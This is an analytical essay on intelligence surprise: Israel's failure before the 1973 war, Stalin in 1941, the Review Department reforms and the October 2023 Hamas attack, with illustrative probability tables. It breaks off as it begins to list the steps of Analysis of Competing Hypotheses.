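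Kipnis thinks the promise also ruled out a full call-up of the reserves. The evidence for this is weaker, since Meir ordered a large call-up the same morning and did not think she had broken her word. Another reason to keep preparations small was that Kissinger might use a rise in tension to force negotiations. When Elazar presented the war plans in May, he said the army did not want "to inflate preparations" that would serve Egypt's political aims without a war.

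### The belief that the regulars would hold

The risk looked safer to Israel's leaders because they did not expect to lose the first battles. Oren thinks the real *konceptzia* of 1973 was the motto "The regulars will block", meaning the standing army could stop an attack until the reserves arrived. By his account, about 36 hours before the war the leaders stopped relying on Aman's estimate and assumed that an attack was possible. They asked Washington to help calm the situation and put the standing army on alert, but they left the reserves at home.

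Oren overstates how much the leaders disagreed with Aman, because Elazar accepted Zeira's assessment at midday on 5 October. But the alert shows that Elazar allowed for the possibility that the assessment was wrong. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* credits him with a clear approach to risk for this reason, but finds that he and Dayan misjudged how long the regular forces could hold out.

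Much of their confidence came from the air force. According to Hacohen, in *The Yom Kippur War*, its commander, Motti Hod, told Elazar in April that his planes could make up for the shortage of tanks in Sinai and "hold off for 24 hours any beachhead". The plan contradicted itself because it counted on the air force to help hold the line from the start but also, as Kipnis points out, gave the pilots two days to destroy the enemy's missile batteries and attack airfields. When the war came, Egyptian missiles kept the pilots from doing much over the canal.

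Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, writes that the leaders thought acting on the signs of war would do more harm than doing nothing, especially three weeks before the election. This is plausible, but he quotes no minister who gave the election as a reason for not mobilizing the reserves. There is much more direct evidence that the election delayed diplomacy.

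### Who took the blame

The Agranat Commission examined the run-up to the war and the fighting until the army had contained the attack. It treated Meir's diplomacy as background. Oren argues that the commission was biased in favour of her and Dayan. Hours before he agreed to serve on the commission, the former chief of staff Yigael Yadin asked Meir's confidants whether she would make him a minister. Some members later admitted that they had thought it crucial to keep her government stable.

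The findings were uneven. The commission held Elazar responsible for failures in intelligence and preparation and recommended his removal. It found that Dayan had not needed to order precautions beyond those the General Staff proposed. Elazar resigned and told the cabinet that the commission "did not treat us according to the same criteria". Rabin, by then a minister, asked whether the government could send the report back. The justice minister said it could not, but added that the commission had not cleared anyone of political responsibility. If the report was an attempt to save Meir, it failed, because public anger continued and she announced her resignation on 10 April, nine days after the report appeared.

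Gershon Hacohen, a retired general, thinks that the emphasis on intelligence suited the army's senior command because it drew attention away from poor war plans and outdated tactics. This seems to conflict with Oren's view that the commission sacrificed the generals to save the politicians. But both can be right, because a commission can dismiss a chief of staff for calling up the reserves too late without examining whether his plan would have worked if they had come on time.

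Evidence that politicians and generals benefited from blaming Aman is a reason to check whether Aman's estimate made as much difference as the commission thought, though it does not make the estimate any better.

### Whether a warning would have changed the decision

One way to test this view is to ask whether the leaders would have mobilised if Aman had told them that war was likely. Bar-Joseph thinks they would have. In a *Haaretz* interview republished by the Canadian Institute for Jewish Research (2023), he blames the surprise on Zeira personally. He says the leaders expected a warning, and the army did not prepare in time because none came.

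Meir's behaviour on 6 October is strong evidence for him. At eight that morning, after Marwan's warning had arrived, Elazar asked her to call up about 200,000 men. Dayan wanted far fewer, because he feared that the Americans would accuse Israel of starting the war. Meir had no military background, and Dayan was the country's most famous soldier, but she sided with Elazar. According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), she had apparently already been sceptical of Aman's confidence that the Arabs feared the Israeli army.

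Doran replies that Meir made this choice when she thought the attack was ten hours away. With three days' notice, Dayan's argument would have seemed stronger, and she might have spent much of that time reassuring Washington. Her decision also followed a report that put the chance of war at 99 per cent, a much stronger warning than "likely".

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of attack exceeds the harm the precaution does divided by the loss it averts. If, to use invented numbers, calling up the reserves does 1 unit of harm and averts a loss of 20, any chance of war above 5% justifies the call-up. But leaders who trust the regulars to hold will think the reserves avert a much smaller loss, perhaps 2, and will wait until the probability exceeds 50%. If an election and a quarrel with Washington raise the harm to 1.6, they will wait until the probability exceeds 80%.

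| What leaders believe | Cost of call-up | Loss averted | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulars may break | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| The regulars will hold | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| The regulars will hold, and a call-up is politically costly | 1.6 | 2 | 80% |

An estimate of 60% would have led to a call-up of the reserves in the second case but not in the third, and Marwan's 99% would have led to one in every case. Meir's order therefore shows that she would act on near-certainty, but not the lowest probability at which she would have acted. Bar-Joseph is probably right that a clear warning from Aman on 4 or 5 October would have produced at least a partial call-up, since Elazar would have asked for one and Meir took his side when he did ask. It is much less clear that she would have ordered a full call-up.

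Doran and Hacohen also doubt that calling up the reserves earlier would have saved the Egyptian front. More reservists could not have helped the pilots get past the missiles, and the tank crews who failed badly in the counterattack of 8 October were reservists following a prepared plan. Hacohen accepts that earlier mobilisation might have helped against Syria.

Mosaic's *No Surprise Surprise Was Indeed the Key Element of the Yom Kippur* (2023) describes the commanders' situation when Dayan visited them early in the war. In the north, General Yitzhak Hofi told him that the Syrians had broken through in the southern Golan and that nothing was left to stop them. In the south, General Shmuel Gonen wanted to fall back to the mountain passes, 40 kilometres from the canal, and wait there for the reserves. An earlier order could have sent both men the troops they lacked, though it could not have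 given them a better plan.

By the evening of 21 June, Stalin took the danger seriously enough to issue Directive No. 1, but the order still forbade anything that might provoke the Germans. He had become more alarmed and wanted his troops readier, but he kept to his policy of avoiding provocation. If an intelligence chief had told him that war was likely, he would probably have ordered more half-measures of this kind. To get a full mobilisation, the chief would have had to convince him that Hitler had already decided to attack, because only then would there have been no point in avoiding provocation.

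### How a policy protects the belief behind it

In both countries, then, the policy rested on a belief about the enemy and made that belief harder to challenge. Stalin's officers could not propose serious preparations without seeming to invite the war he was trying to avoid. Foreigners who warned him seemed to be trying to start that war, and more urgent warnings looked more like the provocation he expected.

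Israel's theory of "secure borders", which Shlaim describes, had a similar effect. Anyone who doubted that the 1967 lines would deter an attack was also questioning whether Israel should keep the land.

Kipnis argues that in December 1971 Nixon and Kissinger secretly agreed to stop pressing Israel for concessions while continuing to supply it with aircraft. Daigle (2014), in *Review Essay on Yigal Kipnis. 1973*, finds no sign of such a bargain in the American records and thinks the Israelis only imagined it. He agrees with Kipnis that the war was avoidable. He also thinks Meir and Dayan were readier to ignore intelligence warnings because they trusted in American backing and had a low opinion of Arab armies.

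Their colleagues had little chance to correct them. On 18 April 1973 Meir discussed the reports of a coming war with Dayan and Israel Galili, a minister without portfolio whom she trusted. Rabin and the deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, who both favoured Kissinger's plan, took no part. Galili asked whether Israel could do anything to prevent the war, and pointed out that it could avoid the "tribulation" by agreeing to talks based on the old border. Meir turned the conversation to petrol supplies and to air-raid shelters filled with old furniture. The three agreed to tell the cabinet that war might break out, but not that negotiations might prevent it.

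## Whether general assumptions or concrete signs should decide

When a government believes that its neighbour will not attack, and then sees the neighbour bringing up bridges and ammunition, it has to decide whether to trust its belief or the evidence. People who blame the prevailing belief for the surprises of 1941 and 1973 think the military preparations should have settled the matter. Those who stress ambiguity and deception reply that such preparations prove little without some idea of what the enemy wants.

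### Ben-Zvi's five surprises

The Israeli scholar Abraham Ben-Zvi (1976), in *Hindsight and Foresight*, distinguishes a threatened government's strategic assumptions from its "tactical assumptions of actualities", which concern what the other state is doing or about to do. Aman's belief that Egypt would wait for bombers was a strategic assumption, and its knowledge that convoys were moving to the canal was a tactical one.

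Ben-Zvi compared five surprises: the German invasion of 1941, Pearl Harbor, China's intervention in Korea, China's border war with India in October 1962, and the war of October 1973. In each case, when the two kinds of belief conflicted, the strategic assumption prevailed and nobody reassessed the situation.

Several of these assumptions failed because officials underestimated how motivated the other side was to act. Before Pearl Harbor, American officials mainly compared Japan's strength with their own and missed how ready its leaders were to take extreme risks. In 1950 they overlooked that China cared more about keeping American troops out of North Korea than Washington cared about putting them there. Israel underestimated how far frustration would push the Arab states to gamble. Ben-Zvi also mentions Norway's foreign minister in 1940, who knew Germany could invade but expected an ultimatum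 first, as Stalin did a year later.

All five cases are surprises, however, so the list leaves out episodes like the one in 1967, when Yariv changed his mind because the signs contradicted the assumption. They are good evidence of how surprises happen, but weaker evidence that signs generally deserve more trust than assumptions.

Ben-Zvi later modified his view of 1973. His second article, *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (Ben-Zvi, 1995), argues that Dayan did let concrete signs overrule his assumption, at least on the Golan. On 24 September General Hofi, the head of Northern Command, told Dayan and the General Staff that Syrian armour was massing at an unprecedented rate. Dayan visited the front two days later. He was most alarmed that Syria had placed its anti-aircraft missiles there and not around Damascus. Thirty-one batteries now covered the Heights, up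 from one in January, and he could think of no harmless reason for this. Israel increased its tanks on the Golan from about 70 in late September to 188 by 5 October.

Dayan changed his mind about Egypt more slowly. Ben-Zvi thinks Dayan did so on the evening of 4 October, after hearing that Soviet aircraft had come for the advisers' families, and that by the next morning every Israeli leader except Zeira expected war on both fronts. This goes too far, because Ben-Zvi places Zamir's warning of an attack at sunset on the 6th early on 5 October, a full day before Israel received it, and Elazar was still accepting Zeira's estimate at midday on the 5th.

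His account of the Golan is more convincing. Dayan recognised the danger there, yet the reinforcements were too few. According to Ben-Zvi, Dayan still assumed that Israel was so much stronger that its regular forces could contain any attack. So a general assumption did prevail on the Golan, but it concerned how a war would go rather than whether one was coming.

### Dahl's precise warnings

Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compares failures with successes, which avoids the main weakness of Ben-Zvi's method. In the roundtable on Bar-Joseph and McDermott's book, Jervis names Dahl as a recent exception to the habit of studying only failures.

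Dahl's "theory of preventive action" requires precise, tactical intelligence that points to a specific threat, and leaders who are willing to listen to it and act. START, an American research consortium on terrorism, contrasts this with the usual view that services fail because they lack imagination or do not "connect the dots". Dahl thinks they more often lack good enough intelligence. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly notes that he blames Pearl Harbor partly on a shortage of tactical intelligence, whereas the conventional view is that the Americans had enough and misunderstood it.

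In *Surprise Attack*, Richard Betts puts almost all the blame on leaders. He argues that intelligence services usually warn them, but they don't believe the warnings. The two views overlap more than they seem to, because a vague warning is easier to disbelieve.

Dahl's theory fits much of 1973. Dayan sent tanks after Hofi described particular forces in a particular place. Meir ordered no call-up after Shalev's briefing on 3 October, but she called up the reserves on the 6th, after Marwan's last report gave a day for the attack. She acted mainly because the intelligence had changed, and probably not because she had become more willing to listen. The 12 October warning of a new Egyptian offensive also fits the theory.

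But a precise report can be wrong. On 30 September 1973, a source gave a definite warning that the attack would come the next day. If Israel had called up its reserves in response, the decision would have looked foolish on 2 October, but the country would have been ready when the attack came on 6 October.

Insisting on precision can also lead analysts to wait. Bar-Joseph has the impression that Aman almost required a definite date from a trustworthy source before it would change its estimate. Its sources in Cairo were so good that analysts thought Egypt could not go to war without one of those sources supplying proof. They therefore gave too little weight to anything short of proof, including a very large number of physical signs.

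Cynthia Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, describes a widely held idea that the evidence gets better and more plentiful as an attack approaches. This was true in 1973, but the most persuasive reports came in the last two days, too late for Israel to carry out its full plan for defending Sinai. Useful signs had arrived earlier. By Ben-Zvi's account, Aman knew on 29 September that Egypt was stockpiling more ammunition than in any previous exercise. On 1 October Israeli lookouts on the canal reported that Egyptian troops were clearing minefields, building roads to the water and bringing up pontoon bridges. None of these signs gave a date, so a leader who waited for precise evidence would not have acted on them.

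### What Aman had promised

Officially, Aman itself relied on concrete signs. Its doctrine held that it would recognise a coming attack from the preparations. This doctrine went back at least to 1960, when Egypt moved forces into Sinai and caught Israel unprepared. In April 1973 Zeira promised Meir several days' notice of a canal crossing. In May he told a parliamentary committee that Aman would not know the Egyptian plans but that there would be signs, and he guaranteed a warning. As far as Bar-Joseph knows, Zeira did not mention the exception that Aman's own collection department had made a year earlier for periods of tension and large exercises.

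The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur war papers reveal failures* describes testimony by General Gonen, the head of Southern Command, about a secret army guide that told soldiers to look for 14 signs of an imminent attack. One was the arrival of Egyptian special forces in the front line.

When the signs came, Aman relied on its reading of Sadat's intentions rather than on them, and Bar-Joseph writes that it gave up its promise almost without noticing. Elazar still counted on the promise and repeated his faith in it during the last weeks. Zeira and Shalev heard him, but Bar-Joseph found no real evidence that either tried to qualify it.

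### The units that expected war

Some officers who knew fewer secrets than the Research Department read the same preparations correctly.

Rami Luntz, the head of naval intelligence, followed changes in the Egyptian navy and concluded that it was preparing for war, not an exercise. According to Bob, Luntz warned the commander of the Israeli navy, Benjamin Telem, on 30 September. The warning did not change Aman's estimate.

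In Southern Command, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov (a different man from the reviewer David Siman-Tov) wrote two papers, on 1 and 3 October, arguing that the exercise might be a cover for an attack. The Agranat Commission found that his superior, David Gedaliah, did not pass them on and left their argument out of the command's report. Gedaliah held them back because he accepted Aman's view.

Hagai Mann, the intelligence officer of Northern Command, thought the Syrian reinforcements were preparations for war, although nobody had told him about King Hussein's warning to Meir. His assessment did not get through to Aman's leaders either, but his commander, Hofi, could speak to Dayan directly. Of these three units, only Northern Command clearly affected what the army did before the last morning, and it did so by bypassing Aman.

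Commanders at the front could see Egypt's preparations. General Albert Mendler led the only armoured division in Sinai and was about to leave for another post. The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment* reports that officers who arrived for his farewell party on 5 October were given a war briefing instead. The Egyptians had been raising their ramparts daily and preparing places to launch boats, and Mendler did not believe it was an exercise.

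Some people inside intelligence also had doubts. Zeira's nephew Yosef, who testified to the Agranat Commission, had not accepted the exercise as an explanation, given how the Egyptian troops were moving and how heavily they were armed. He described an atmosphere that intimidated dissenters and said he had to leave a meeting because he would not retract his view.

The outsiders may have succeeded because they had not seen the excellent secret reports behind the conception, so they had less reason to explain the bridges away. They also watched one sector closely and knew what was normal there. But an army has many intelligence officers, some of whom will expect war in any tense week, and historians looking back naturally find the ones who were right.

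### Capabilities and intentions

After the 1973 war, the argument turned to whether an intelligence service should report mainly on an enemy's capabilities, meaning what it could do with the forces it has, or on its intentions, meaning what it plans to do. Photographs can reveal a good deal about capabilities, but a leader can hide his intentions or change them overnight. Some Israeli officers concluded that Aman should concentrate on capabilities.

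Zeira used the distinction to defend himself. He and Israel Tal, the deputy chief of staff in 1973, argued that Aman had given the leaders superb information about the Arabs' preparations and ability to attack, and that experienced men such as Dayan could then decide for themselves what to do. This argument has some support, since Dayan drew his own conclusion about the Golan and acted on it.

Bar-Joseph agrees that Aman generally described the preparations faithfully, but objects that it avoided saying that both armies could now attack without further notice. This is a little unfair, because Shalev told Meir on 3 October that they could attack from their existing positions. Bar-Joseph's stronger objection is that Aman attached a firm judgement that war was unlikely, and readers naturally understood the facts in light of it. They could have challenged the judgement, but he finds no sign that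 Meir or Dayan pressed Zeira to explain why his reassurance didn't match the signs.

The distinction between capabilities and intentions is less clear than either side made it. A standing army's permanent strength is evidence only of what it could do. Moving a bridging battalion to the front makes the army more able to attack and is also some evidence that it intends to, because the move costs money and a peaceful neighbour would seldom make it. Aman listed such moves under capabilities and then estimated intentions as if they had not happened.

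Capabilities can also be as hard to judge as intentions. In 1971 and 1972 Israel learned that Egypt's general staff feared disaster if its troops crossed the canal without air cover. By the spring of 1973 the Egyptians were more confident, because new Soviet missiles could shield a shallow advance. Aman reported the missiles as they arrived, but the Israeli command kept its old opinion of the Egyptian army. Ben-Zvi suggests that the leaders noticed changes in intentions more readily because troops moved suddenly, while Egypt's strength grew gradually.

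Aman made a similar mistake about Iraq during the war. A reliable source said that an Iraqi armoured brigade would reach Damascus on the morning of 11 October, and photographs showed forces gathering south of the city. But Aman had estimated that Iraq would hold back its troops until victory was certain, or that they were coming to be seen and not to fight. On the night of the 11th the deputy chief of staff said the forces in the photographs were Iraqi, but Aman's representative replied that Aman had no clear information. At midday on the 12th an Israeli division on the Golan saw tanks approaching from the south-east, and only later learned that they were Iraqi.

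### The cost of following the signs

If Israel had mobilised on the evidence of military preparations alone, it would have done so often. Egypt had alarmed it at the end of 1971, at the end of 1972 and in the spring of 1973, so the call-up of October 1973 might have been the fourth in two years. Being right once in four call-ups could still be worthwhile if each did little harm compared with the loss that the correct one averted. But Egypt could have exploited the rule by holding exercises to provoke call-ups. Its soldiers were already in uniform, so an exercise caused it fairly little disruption, while each Israeli call-up took workers from their jobs. Amos Yadlin, a later head of Aman, argued in 2013 that an intelligence service that did not judge intentions would keep Israel permanently on alert.

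Choosing between the two rules requires knowing how often each fails when they conflict. That would mean counting four kinds of episode, but the studies mainly cover those in which an attack was coming.

| | An attack was coming | No attack was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders kept to their assumption | Ben-Zvi's five surprises | The canal at the end of 1972, after Sadat put off his plan |
| Leaders acted on the signs | Dahl's prevented attacks | Perhaps the Israeli alert of May 1973 |

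The right-hand column is the hardest to fill. Historians seldom write about wars that did not happen, and when leaders go on alert and no attack follows, the alert may have been unnecessary or may have deterred the enemy. It is still uncertain which was true of Israel's alert in May 1973.

A more practical test is whether the signs before real attacks differ from those in false alarms. In 1973 they did, since the deployments of October were much fuller than those of May and the Soviet departure was new. This favours a mixed rule: analysts can use a general assumption to explain preparations that have passed harmlessly before, but must drop it when several new ones appear together. Dayan reasoned roughly like this about the Syrian missiles. The rule is harder to apply against an enemy who has never exercised on such a scale, because almost everything is new.

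As another test, historians could compare the dissenting units' October reports with their earlier ones. If naval intelligence had also predicted war in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, its success in October would mean little. If it had predicted war only in October, it was probably reading the signs better than Aman was.

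## Whether the safeguards built after 1973 work

Several Israeli officers read the Egyptian and Syrian preparations correctly in October 1973, but the national estimate hardly changed. The reforms that followed the war aimed to ensure that such officers were heard. Israel's half-century of experience with these reforms is evidence, though poorly controlled, of whether an organisation can protect itself from its own assumptions.

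### The reforms

The Agranat Commission objected that the government had only one intelligence estimate to rely on. It recommended that the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry build up research staffs, so that another body might notice if Aman became attached to a wrong theory. It also recommended an intelligence adviser to help the prime minister compare the different assessments.

Yigael Yadin, the commission's senior military member, had already proposed much the same thing in 1963, after the Mossad and Aman disagreed about rockets that German engineers were building in Egypt. Oren writes that nobody acted on the proposal until Yadin used the commission to revive it.

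Getting estimates from several research bodies protects a government only if those bodies err independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each body misses a coming attack 40% of the time. If three bodies err independently, all three miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But suppose most of their errors come from a shared theory that misleads all three at once 30% of the time. All three then miss the attack about 30% of the time, and the two extra bodies add little protection. The United States had many intelligence agencies in 2003, and their prevailing assessment of Iraq's weapons was still wrong.

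In 1999 Israel's State Comptroller found that nobody had clearly divided responsibilities among the research units of Aman, the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service. Oren adds that a prime minister who hears four estimates may still choose the wrong one. He thinks the main benefit of the new research staffs was the able people they recruited from universities and the army.

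Aman's new chief, Shlomo Gazit, chose not to investigate the failure in depth, partly to restore morale. According to Bar-Joseph's 2023 preface, Gazit instead set up a Review Department and invited any intelligence officer whose assessment differed from the consensus to send it directly to the head of Aman. The department's nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite stands to reason". The department's officers look for weak assumptions in Aman's estimates and sometimes write a formal paper arguing the opposite case, whether or not they believe it.

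### Sadat's visit to Jerusalem

The first major test of the safeguards again came from Egypt. Between the end of the war and November 1977, Egypt sent Israel many signals that it wanted peace. It kept the agreements it had signed, reopened the Suez Canal to shipping and rebuilt the cities along it, which would have been in the line of fire in another war. Its army had not fully recovered. Yet Aman still regarded Egypt as the main enemy to prepare against, and it doubted Sadat's sincerity until the eve of his landing at Ben-Gurion airport. Some in Aman thought the visit might be a deception.

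Aman had a decent excuse for this, since Sadat had deceived Israel four years earlier and a mistaken belief in peace could have done far more harm than a mistaken suspicion. But it had again kept an old view of Egypt while evidence against that view accumulated. Its analysts seem to have learned from the 1973 failure to fear missing a war, more than they learned to notice when Egypt's policy had changed.

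### The Review Department's record

Former heads of the Review Department describe some of its cases in *The Devil's Advocate*, a Hebrew book that David Siman-Tov, David Sternberg and Doron Matza published in 2023. The book acknowledges that these are one side's recollections.

The best-known case concerns southern Lebanon, where Israel had for years held a strip of land under attack from the Shia movement Hezbollah. Aman predicted that if Israel left without Syrian agreement, Hezbollah would follow it to the border and attack northern Israel. On 27 March 1998 the Review Department's head, Shmuel Even, argued the opposite. He wrote that withdrawal would give Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon something they had wanted for years, and that they would not risk bringing the Israeli army back. Aman's leaders discussed his paper and rejected it. In early 2000 an officer in the research division wrote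 a contrary paper with a similar conclusion, but it did not change the estimate either.

Israel withdrew in May 2000, and attacks along the border fell in the following years, although Hezbollah abducted soldiers that October and another abduction led to war in 2006. The department had been right about the near future. The prime minister, Ehud Barak, listened to its arguments, but he had already decided to withdraw, so they can hardly have been the reason for his decision.

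The second case began with a lecture in April 2003, in which Shlomo Kashi, then the department's head, taught naval intelligence officers to start from a hypothesis and look for evidence. The class chose to examine whether Hezbollah had missiles that could hit Israeli ships. The official answer was no. Kashi asked whether Iran had such missiles, whether it would refuse to give them to Hezbollah, and whether Hezbollah would turn them down, a question the class thought ridiculous.

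Kashi then searched Aman's files and found several reports of such missiles, some pointing to a particular type, the C-802. He wrote to naval intelligence. Its officers drafted a reply, arguing partly that Iran would not give such a sophisticated weapon to a terrorist organisation, but never sent it. On 14 July 2006 a lieutenant colonel wrote to colleagues that Hezbollah had such missiles, relying mostly on what he called a gut feeling. Later that day a Hezbollah missile hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* and killed four of its crew.

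In both cases the department was right, but the estimate did not change. Its former officers reply that accuracy is the wrong test. If a handful of reviewers regularly outguessed the whole research division, they say, Aman should replace the division with the reviewers. The former officers would instead judge the department by whether it makes senior officers and analysts think more carefully. That is a fair definition of the job, but it is hard to check, and these two cases suggest the department did not do it well. Kashi concedes that the department was much weaker at persuading than at analysing.

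The role itself causes part of the problem. If a reviewer argues the contrary case whatever the evidence, readers learn nothing from the fact that he objects and have to judge his reasons. Those reasons were often deductive. Kashi believed that Hezbollah secretly wanted Israel to stay in Lebanon, but he had little direct evidence, so his colleagues found the claim easy to dismiss. Kashi also remarks that people get used to warnings.

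A former deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post, lists other weaknesses. The department's head answers to the head of Aman, who controls his promotion. His small staff has to work largely from finished summaries, which already contain the interpretation the department is supposed to challenge. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), a sympathetic review of *The Devil's Advocate*, reports the finding that the department was most effective when the head of Aman trusted its chief. This means that the department, a safeguard against an overconfident head of Aman, worked best under one who was already open to doubt.

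The right to send a dissenting view upward had even less effect. During the long argument over Lebanon, Kashi seems to have been the only person in the research division who used it, and he did so in his earlier posts there.

### What Israel believed about Hamas

On 7 October 2023 thousands of fighters from Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. The Israeli army's inquiries, published in February 2025, traced the surprise to a belief that Israel had deterred Hamas. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports that this belief took hold after an 11-day war in May 2021, in which Israel thought it had inflicted heavy losses on Hamas. In September 2022 the head of Aman, Aharon Haliva, said publicly that Gaza would stay quiet for at least five years.

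Bar-Joseph compares the two failures in *Between Two Failures*, an essay written after those inquiries. He finds that behind the belief that Hamas was deterred was a second belief, that Israel would get warning even if deterrence failed. Leaders in 2023 relied on what the Israeli press calls "the secret tool", a costly set of technical projects that gave access to Hamas's secrets, just as leaders in 1973 had relied on the special means of collection.

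Confidence in this source led the agencies to neglect others. Aman's agent-running unit had stopped recruiting in Gaza more than a decade earlier. Aman broke up its open-source unit in 2021. Its signals unit, 8200, stopped listening to the walkie-talkies Hamas used when it practised capturing Israeli villages, although Israeli civilians could hear them. In Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Roni Numa, a reserve general whom the army asked to investigate, also blames reliance on technology.

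Bar-Joseph also cites the political belief that Hamas rule in Gaza served Israel as a counterweight to the Palestinian Authority in the West Bank. He attributes this belief to the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who denies that he wanted to strengthen Hamas.

Between March and July 2023, Aman sent Netanyahu four letters warning that Israel's bitter dispute over judicial reform was eroding deterrence by making the country look weak to its enemies. It did not apply the same reasoning to Gaza, and continued to think that Hamas was neither interested in a large war nor preparing for one.

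### The captured plan

Israel had Hamas's plan for the attack, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall". It described an assault that would overwhelm the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border, and capture Israeli communities. Bar-Joseph writes that Israeli intelligence obtained one version in 2018 and a fuller one in the spring of 2022. The German broadcaster DW, summarising the army's report, says military intelligence was still unaware of the plan in May 2021. These accounts conflict unless military intelligence had the 2018 version without recognising what it was.

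Officers mostly treated the plan as an ambition that Hamas could not carry out. In July 2022 the head of the army's operations division wrote that it marked a shift towards a large offensive inside Israel. But the Operations Directorate discussed it only twice that year, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. The same article describes testimony that nobody had told some of the commanders who examined the plan during the final year that Israel had found its core in 2018. This omission mattered because a plan developed over four or five years is better evidence of intent than a new one. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, knew nothing about the plan, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*.

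Some junior people did connect the plan with what Hamas was doing. A sergeant in Unit 8200, known as V, noticed that Hamas was practising it. The American research institute IDA quotes her email to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and other senior officers, in which she wrote that it was "no longer a plan only on paper" and compared her message to blowing a ram's horn to warn the nation. About two months before the attack, an officer in the division's intelligence section made the same connection. Women soldiers who watched the border on screens reported that Hamas was training more and that trucks carrying fighters were driving near the fence.

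The Gaza Division's intelligence officer dismissed the idea of a large attack as "pompous" and "not serious", and did not raise it when Halevi toured the division about a month before the war. (The High Court cleared the press to name him in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*.) Much the same thing happened in Southern Command in 1973, when David Gedaliah left Lieutenant Siman-Tov's argument out of the command's report, so fifty years of reform had not stopped a single sceptical superior from blocking a warning.

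The resemblance to 1973 has limits. In January 1973 Aman had reports of the meeting at which Sadat ordered his generals to prepare for war. According to Israel365 News, the Israeli army now thinks that Hamas decided on a large attack in April 2022 and settled the date in May 2023. Israel learned of neither decision. Armies draw up many plans they never use, so an analyst could reasonably have doubted in 2022 that Hamas would carry this one out. But with villages a short distance from the fence, it was much harder to justify doing so little to defend against it.

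### The last night

In the hours before Hamas attacked, Israel picked up several unusual signs. One was the activation of Israeli SIM cards that the Shin Bet had arranged for Hamas to acquire, so that their use would warn of an attack. Tamir Hayman, a former head of Aman, called them a red button that "screams war" when it flashes.

Senior officers conferred by telephone. According to JNS's *Report IDF was aware of unusual Hamas activity hours before Oct 7*, the head of the Operations Directorate, Oded Basyuk, then wrote down three possibilities: Hamas was holding a drill, preparing to defend itself against an Israeli attack, or about to attack. Aman had used the first two to explain Egypt's deployment in 1973.

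Basyuk's list improved on Aman's digest of 5 October 1973 because it included the correct possibility alongside the others without calling it unlikely. But it had little effect. Basyuk ordered a review of air defences around a gas rig, but neither the chief of staff nor the commanders of the southern region and the Gaza Division put the troops on alert. An alert that night would have meant some lost sleep and perhaps the loss of a secret source, while an attack threatened thousands of civilians, so the third possibility did not have to be likely to justify an alert.

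### What the Review Department wrote

The Review Department did its job in 2023, if its head's account is right. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report on a letter he wrote that December. In the letter, he recalled sending papers with his warnings to decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He said he also gave the warnings at Aman's annual strategic assessment on the 26th and to Haliva the next day.

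He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw its position threatened by Israel's move towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and by the Palestinian Authority's recovery. He reasoned from the enemy's political problem, as the State Department's analysts had in May 1973, when they foresaw a war by autumn. He does not seem to have predicted a ground invasion or used the signs from the border, so a reader who believed him might have expected rocket fire instead.

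Bar-Joseph's essay contradicts this account. He writes that, as far as anyone knows, nobody of middle or senior rank in Israeli intelligence challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. An army official quoted in JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct 7* likewise found no systematic or significant effort to challenge it, and "no deep discussion of the question: What if we are wrong?"

The department head named dates and recipients in his letter, which would be foolish to invent, though he wrote it after the disaster and had his reputation to think of. ICGS, an Israeli research group, also reports that in 2017, when Halevi was head of Aman, the department drafted a document challenging the same view of Hamas. The papers probably existed but left so little trace that a leading historian of Israeli intelligence could overlook them, which is roughly what one would expect when a department's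 job is to dissent.

### What the inquiries disagree about

The later inquiries blamed other bodies as well as Aman. In November 2025 an expert panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed the army's investigations and named six main causes, including a failure to engage with "Jericho Wall", according to Israel Today (2025). The panel also faulted the General Staff for underestimating Hamas and the Operations Directorate for not preparing for a surprise war, Israel National News reports.

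Analysts still dispute whether Israel lacked information in 2023 or misread it. Bar-Joseph calls 1973 almost entirely a failure of judgement and 2023 basically a failure of collection, because no source reported that Hamas had decided to attack. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's research division, argues in *The Perfect Storm* that Israel had the information and misjudged its meaning. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the agencies had stopped collecting partly because they thought they understood Hamas. If Bar-Joseph is right, a better Review Department would have helped less, because it could only reinterpret what Aman already had.

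Another explanation is that the safeguards lost their purpose. Guterman, Siman-Tov and Eran argue that Aman once organised its work around warning of war, but stopped doing so over several decades. In 2013 Amos Yadlin made the opposite complaint, that the trauma of 1973 still made Aman too preoccupied with warning. Both could be true of different periods, and an agency that overcorrects for the problem Yadlin described will stop treating warning as central, as Guterman and his colleagues say Aman did.

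Bar-Joseph also thinks there was less dissent in 2023 than in 1973. In Milshtein's *50 years and one day* (2026), he says that Zeira ignored many worried voices within Aman, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. If so, the reforms did not preserve the disagreement that existed in Aman in 1973. The comparison may slightly understate the dissent in 2023, because historians have had decades to find the dissenters of 1973.

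### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Organisations can also try to change how each analyst reasons. Brookings recommends separate meetings at which analysts question their basic assumptions, with outsiders present, and a fully worked-out alternative theory that collectors also try to support. These are sensible suggestions, but its essay offers no test of them. Researchers have tested a related technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It has eight steps:

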